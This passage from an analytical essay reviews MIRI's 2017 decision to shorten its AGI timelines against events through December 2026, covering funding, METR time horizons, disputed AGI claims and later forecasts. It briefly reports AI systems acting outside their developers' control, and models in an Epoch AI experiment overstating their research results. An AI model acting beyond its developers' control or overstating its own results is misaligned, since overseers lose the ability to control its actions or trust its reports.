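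Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, objected to the word "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. He also thought Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. He said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of those she criticised were AI professors. Taylor agreed that people also faced pressure towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, and said one could take account of both kinds of pressure. Another commenter pointed out that many AI researchers remembered earlier funding collapses and preferred long timelines because they seemed more respectable.

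A commenter who worked at MIRI, writing in a personal capacity, dismissed the optimism of technology executives but thought it unreasonable to demand open discussion of a technology that could be dangerous. The commenter argued that someone who expected AGI soon because two particular techniques would fit together could not explain this without encouraging others to combine them. Another reply suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning rested on technical arguments they would not share. This would have answered much of Taylor's complaint with little downside. MIRI had disclosed less than this in 2017, when it announced a change in its average probability without giving the probability.

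About six years later, one of the original commenters, who had warned in 2019 that public enthusiasm for AI was heading for a crash, admitted to having greatly underestimated AI's practical impact. The commenter, who was not Taylor, also said that AI's promoters had been right that people underrated it. This counts against dismissing the promoters' predictions because of their incentives. It doesn't help outsiders judge a forecast whose reasons they can't see, and Taylor's essay was stronger on that problem.

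### The end of the 2017 research

MIRI ended its main private project less than four years after starting it. In December 2019 it had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders were even less able to judge, because MIRI had published so little of the work.

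MIRI stopped the research partly because of timelines. Soares said they had come to feel they were moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He compared the field to a team with a deadline, which should drop a slow project if another is more likely to be finished in time. MIRI had no replacement ready, and its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

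In 2017 shorter timelines had been an argument for research that could produce results sooner. MIRI then put much of its effort into a project that needed a lot of time, and gave it up partly because time seemed short. The original choice was still defensible if MIRI was right that no quicker method would work, since a project with a low chance of success was then the best option available. Stopping after a few years also limited the loss. But the choice depended heavily on MIRI's judgement that nobody could make systems based on gradient descent safe.

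### From research to policy

MIRI spent the next few years looking for another approach. In 2022 a staff member explained that some researchers were still pursuing its older programmes, but that Yudkowsky and Soares thought this work was progressing too slowly, given how soon they expected AGI. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

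The change also affected agent foundations, which had continued after the 2017 research ended. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI closed its agent foundations team in mid-2024. Demski, one of the four researchers whose arrival MIRI announced in July 2017, lost his job in the closure.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. That December, in its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) described its work as raising an alarm about the race to build such systems. It expected its spending for the year to total about $7.1 million, and *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gave a median budget of $8 million for 2026.

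The fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI later received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

MIRI's policy work centres on an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train AI systems, track advanced chips to check compliance, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. MIRI wanted closer relations with the leading laboratories in 2017, but it now wants governments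 to stop them from building superintelligence.

By early November 2026 MIRI was arguing that a global conversation about AI had begun. It pointed to incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control, to calls for a possible slowdown from AI company heads and more than a thousand employees, and to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, said in September that the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). MIRI had also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation on AI, since the kind of agreement it proposes would need China's support.

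## How the forecast compares with events up to December 2026

Nobody can yet say whether MIRI's forecast was right. By December 2026, just over half of the about 17 years and 8 months between the post and the start of 2035 had passed. The post gave no test for AGI, so people may disagree about the result even in 2035, and it gave no probabilities to score. An example can still show how much a moderate increase in probability could have improved or worsened a forecast's score.

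### Scoring a change in probability

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is (p − x)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The illustrative move from 20 to 30 percent would improve the score from 0.64 to 0.49 if the event happens and worsen it from 0.04 to 0.09 if it doesn't.

| Outcome | Score at 20% | Score at 30% | Effect of the move |
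|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2035 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 better |
| No AGI before 2035 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 worse |

Let q be the probability that someone making the best possible use of the evidence in 2017 would have given. The average gain from the move is 0.15q − 0.05(1 − q), or 0.2q − 0.05, which is positive only if q is above 25 percent, halfway between the two forecasts. A move from 40 to 50 percent would produce an average gain only if q were above 45 percent, so nobody can tell which threshold applies without MIRI's figures.

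Suppose MIRI had spread its 30 percent probability of AGI evenly over the whole period. If AGI has not arrived by December 2026, about 16 of those 30 percentage points covered years that have already passed, and the probability of AGI in the remaining eight years falls to about 16 percent. Anyone who now gives a much higher figure would need strong evidence since 2017. Going from 16 to 70 percent, for example, takes a likelihood ratio of about 12, compared with 1.7 for MIRI's original update.

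### Money, goals and revenue

MIRI expected excitement and funding to draw more talent into AI, and funding did increase. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Fortune reported from Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 that the company alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

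The supply of research talent grew in a way MIRI had not mentioned, because AI systems now do some of the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore face the problem that Taylor complained about in 2019, though METR published its estimate and said how much of the supporting evidence was missing.

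AGI has also become a common goal for AI companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, now one of the leading laboratories, in 2021, four years after MIRI's post. This supports MIRI's observation that AGI was attracting more people, but it is some evidence against MIRI's conclusion that shorter timelines left less room for important newcomers.

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

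According to Fortune, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge. The operating loss was only about 3 percent of revenue, so the business is close to covering its running costs. The spending commitments are a bigger risk because meeting them depends on revenue continuing to grow. No AI winter has come, so MIRI's reason has held up so far, but a collapse in funding would now involve far larger sums.

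### Whether existing techniques were enough

MIRI had concluded from AlphaGo that AGI needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs than it had thought. Whether later progress supports this conclusion depends on whether the transformer, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning for reasoning count as conceptual breakthroughs.

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, about six weeks after MIRI's post. For each word in a passage, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It then calculates

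softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all the words, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ measures how well each word's query matches every word's key, and the softmax function turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. Each word receives a weighted average of the values, so it can draw on any relevant word in the passage. Earlier language networks mostly processed one word after another, but a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors and makes very large training runs practical.

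In pretraining, developers train such a network to predict the next word in a very large collection of text before adapting it to particular uses. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

If these are conceptual breakthroughs, the field needed at least three more after AlphaGo and found them within a decade. MIRI would then have been right to shorten its timelines but partly wrong about why, since progress would have depended on new ideas arriving quickly. The transformer is the best candidate for such a breakthrough, because scaling up the language networks that existed in April 2017 would not have produced the same results.

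The opposite argument is that researchers mostly combined and scaled up existing methods. Translation networks used attention before 2017, language models are much older, and AlphaGo learned by reinforcement from games with a definite winner. A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted the transformer as the decade's only major innovation and attributed almost everything else to incremental progress and scaling. The commenter took this as a sign that new architectures arrive very slowly, but MIRI would see it as a reason to think AGI might not need many.

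By MIRI's own standard, there have probably been few large conceptual advances. If AlphaGo was not one, pretraining and reinforcement learning for reasoning hardly qualify either, though the transformer is a borderline case. MIRI's narrower claim, that current methods run into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled, has held up well however the advances are counted. In March 2025 Todd expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while answering and software that lets models act as agents to all keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

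### How close AI is to AGI

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defined it as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t is

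1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length t at which that probability is one half.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Although 27 hours is more than three working days, this does not mean that a model can replace an employee for that long, since it fails half of such tasks and the tasks come with clear instructions.

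The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

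AI has progressed fastest in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The 2016 survey's 43-year estimate for journal-quality proofs also looks far too long now.

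AI does much worse at inventing research methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to devise a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

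METR got a similar result when it asked models to design new evaluations for its staff to use. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A plausible cause of this gap is that reinforcement learning needs plenty of quick, reliable feedback. A proof checker can provide it, but finding out whether a research direction is good may take months.

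This was also the weakest point in the inference from AlphaGo. AI's record since 2017 suggests that far more intellectual work, including computer-checked proofs and many programming tasks, has a clear score like Go's than a sceptic would have guessed. It doesn't yet show that AI can learn work without a clear score in the same way.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in ordinary work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap does not refute METR's figures, because the two kinds of horizon measure different work. But AGI also has to handle messy work, and on the companies' evidence it is further away than the benchmarks suggest.

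### Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

Some industry leaders think AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Their claims also call for caution because both men lead companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI.

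OpenAI did not officially declare that it had achieved AGI. Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, called Astra "proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) because public evidence did not show human-level ability across the full range of real life or in open-ended invention. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists also disputed the claim that the AGI era had arrived.

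AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra with many proposed tests and noted that the field has no generally accepted test. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs that test, warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The critic Gary Marcus responded to Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. A system would have to complete at least eight of them.

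Whether AGI exists, in the sense of AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, depends on what counts as a task. Current systems probably qualify if tasks are exam questions, proofs and well-specified programs, but they don't if tasks include the projects that a scientist or manager carries out over several months, which make up a large part of human intellectual work. On balance, the evidence is therefore against Huang and Brockman, though less clearly than it would have been a year earlier. If they are right, the illustrative move from 20 to 30 percent has already improved the forecast's score by 0.15, eight years before the deadline.

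### Forecasts since 2017

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of the following years. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI model, using comparisons ranging from a human lifetime of learning to all of evolution, and then estimated when someone could afford it. Her median was around 2050, with a 10 percent chance by the early 2030s. Yudkowsky thought the premises were unsound and declined to give a probability distribution of his own, but conceded in December 2021 that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

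In 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. In January 2026 she expected the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative, though the 95 percent interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

MIRI never published a new average. In a 2023 online discussion, a commenter who knew its staff corrected someone who thought MIRI was over 90 percent confident of AGI within 15 years. The commenter wrote that some staff put the probability of AGI by about 2038 at 50 percent, and that Yudkowsky's estimate was probably higher. Staff with a median of 2038 would put the probability of AGI by 2035 somewhat below 50 percent. They could therefore have agreed with the 2017 statement that there was a medium-to-high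 probability of no AGI by 2035, though probably not with the high end of that range.

Machine-learning researchers also shortened their timelines. In the late-2023 round of Grace's survey, 2,778 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, about 14 years earlier than respondents had in 2016.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The group presented this as one plausible course of events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75 percent. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median date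 for when a leading company would rather keep an AI than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

METR's assessment of Anthropic then sharply changed the group's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They now expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary in 2027, and put the probability of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That is a stricter standard than AGI, so their probability of AGI before 2035 must be at least as high and is presumably much higher.

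Several of the group's simpler methods give late 2027 or 2028, but they all extrapolate from recent progress, so they could all be wrong if progress slows. The group also says METR's report influenced it more than any other source, and a forecast that relies so heavily on redacted evidence deserves less confidence than its numbers imply. Still, caution about short timelines has a poor recent record. Todd found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

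### Whether MIRI moved too far or not far enough

Judging by what is known in December 2026, MIRI probably did not shorten its timelines enough. Its reasons have mostly held up, and AGI before 2035 now looks considerably more likely than a moderate increase from a low starting probability would suggest. Some of its contemporaries went further. One participant later recalled that in 2017 eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve for when they expected AGI, and that the median of their median dates was 2034. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 50 percent forecast of AGI before 2035 scores 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then, while a 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if it does.

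That doesn't make a moderate change to timelines unreasonable in 2017. The transformer was not yet public, AlphaGo was a narrow success, and MIRI's other reasons overlapped. A larger change would have needed evidence that MIRI had not presented, such as a model of how performance would grow with computing power.

The increase could still prove too large. Current methods may remain inadequate for open-ended work for another decade, or the money may run out before AI can do it. Governments might also agree to the halt that MIRI now advocates. AGI would then fail to arrive by 2035 for a political reason that MIRI did not consider in the post, and the increase would worsen its Brier score even if it had judged the technology correctly.
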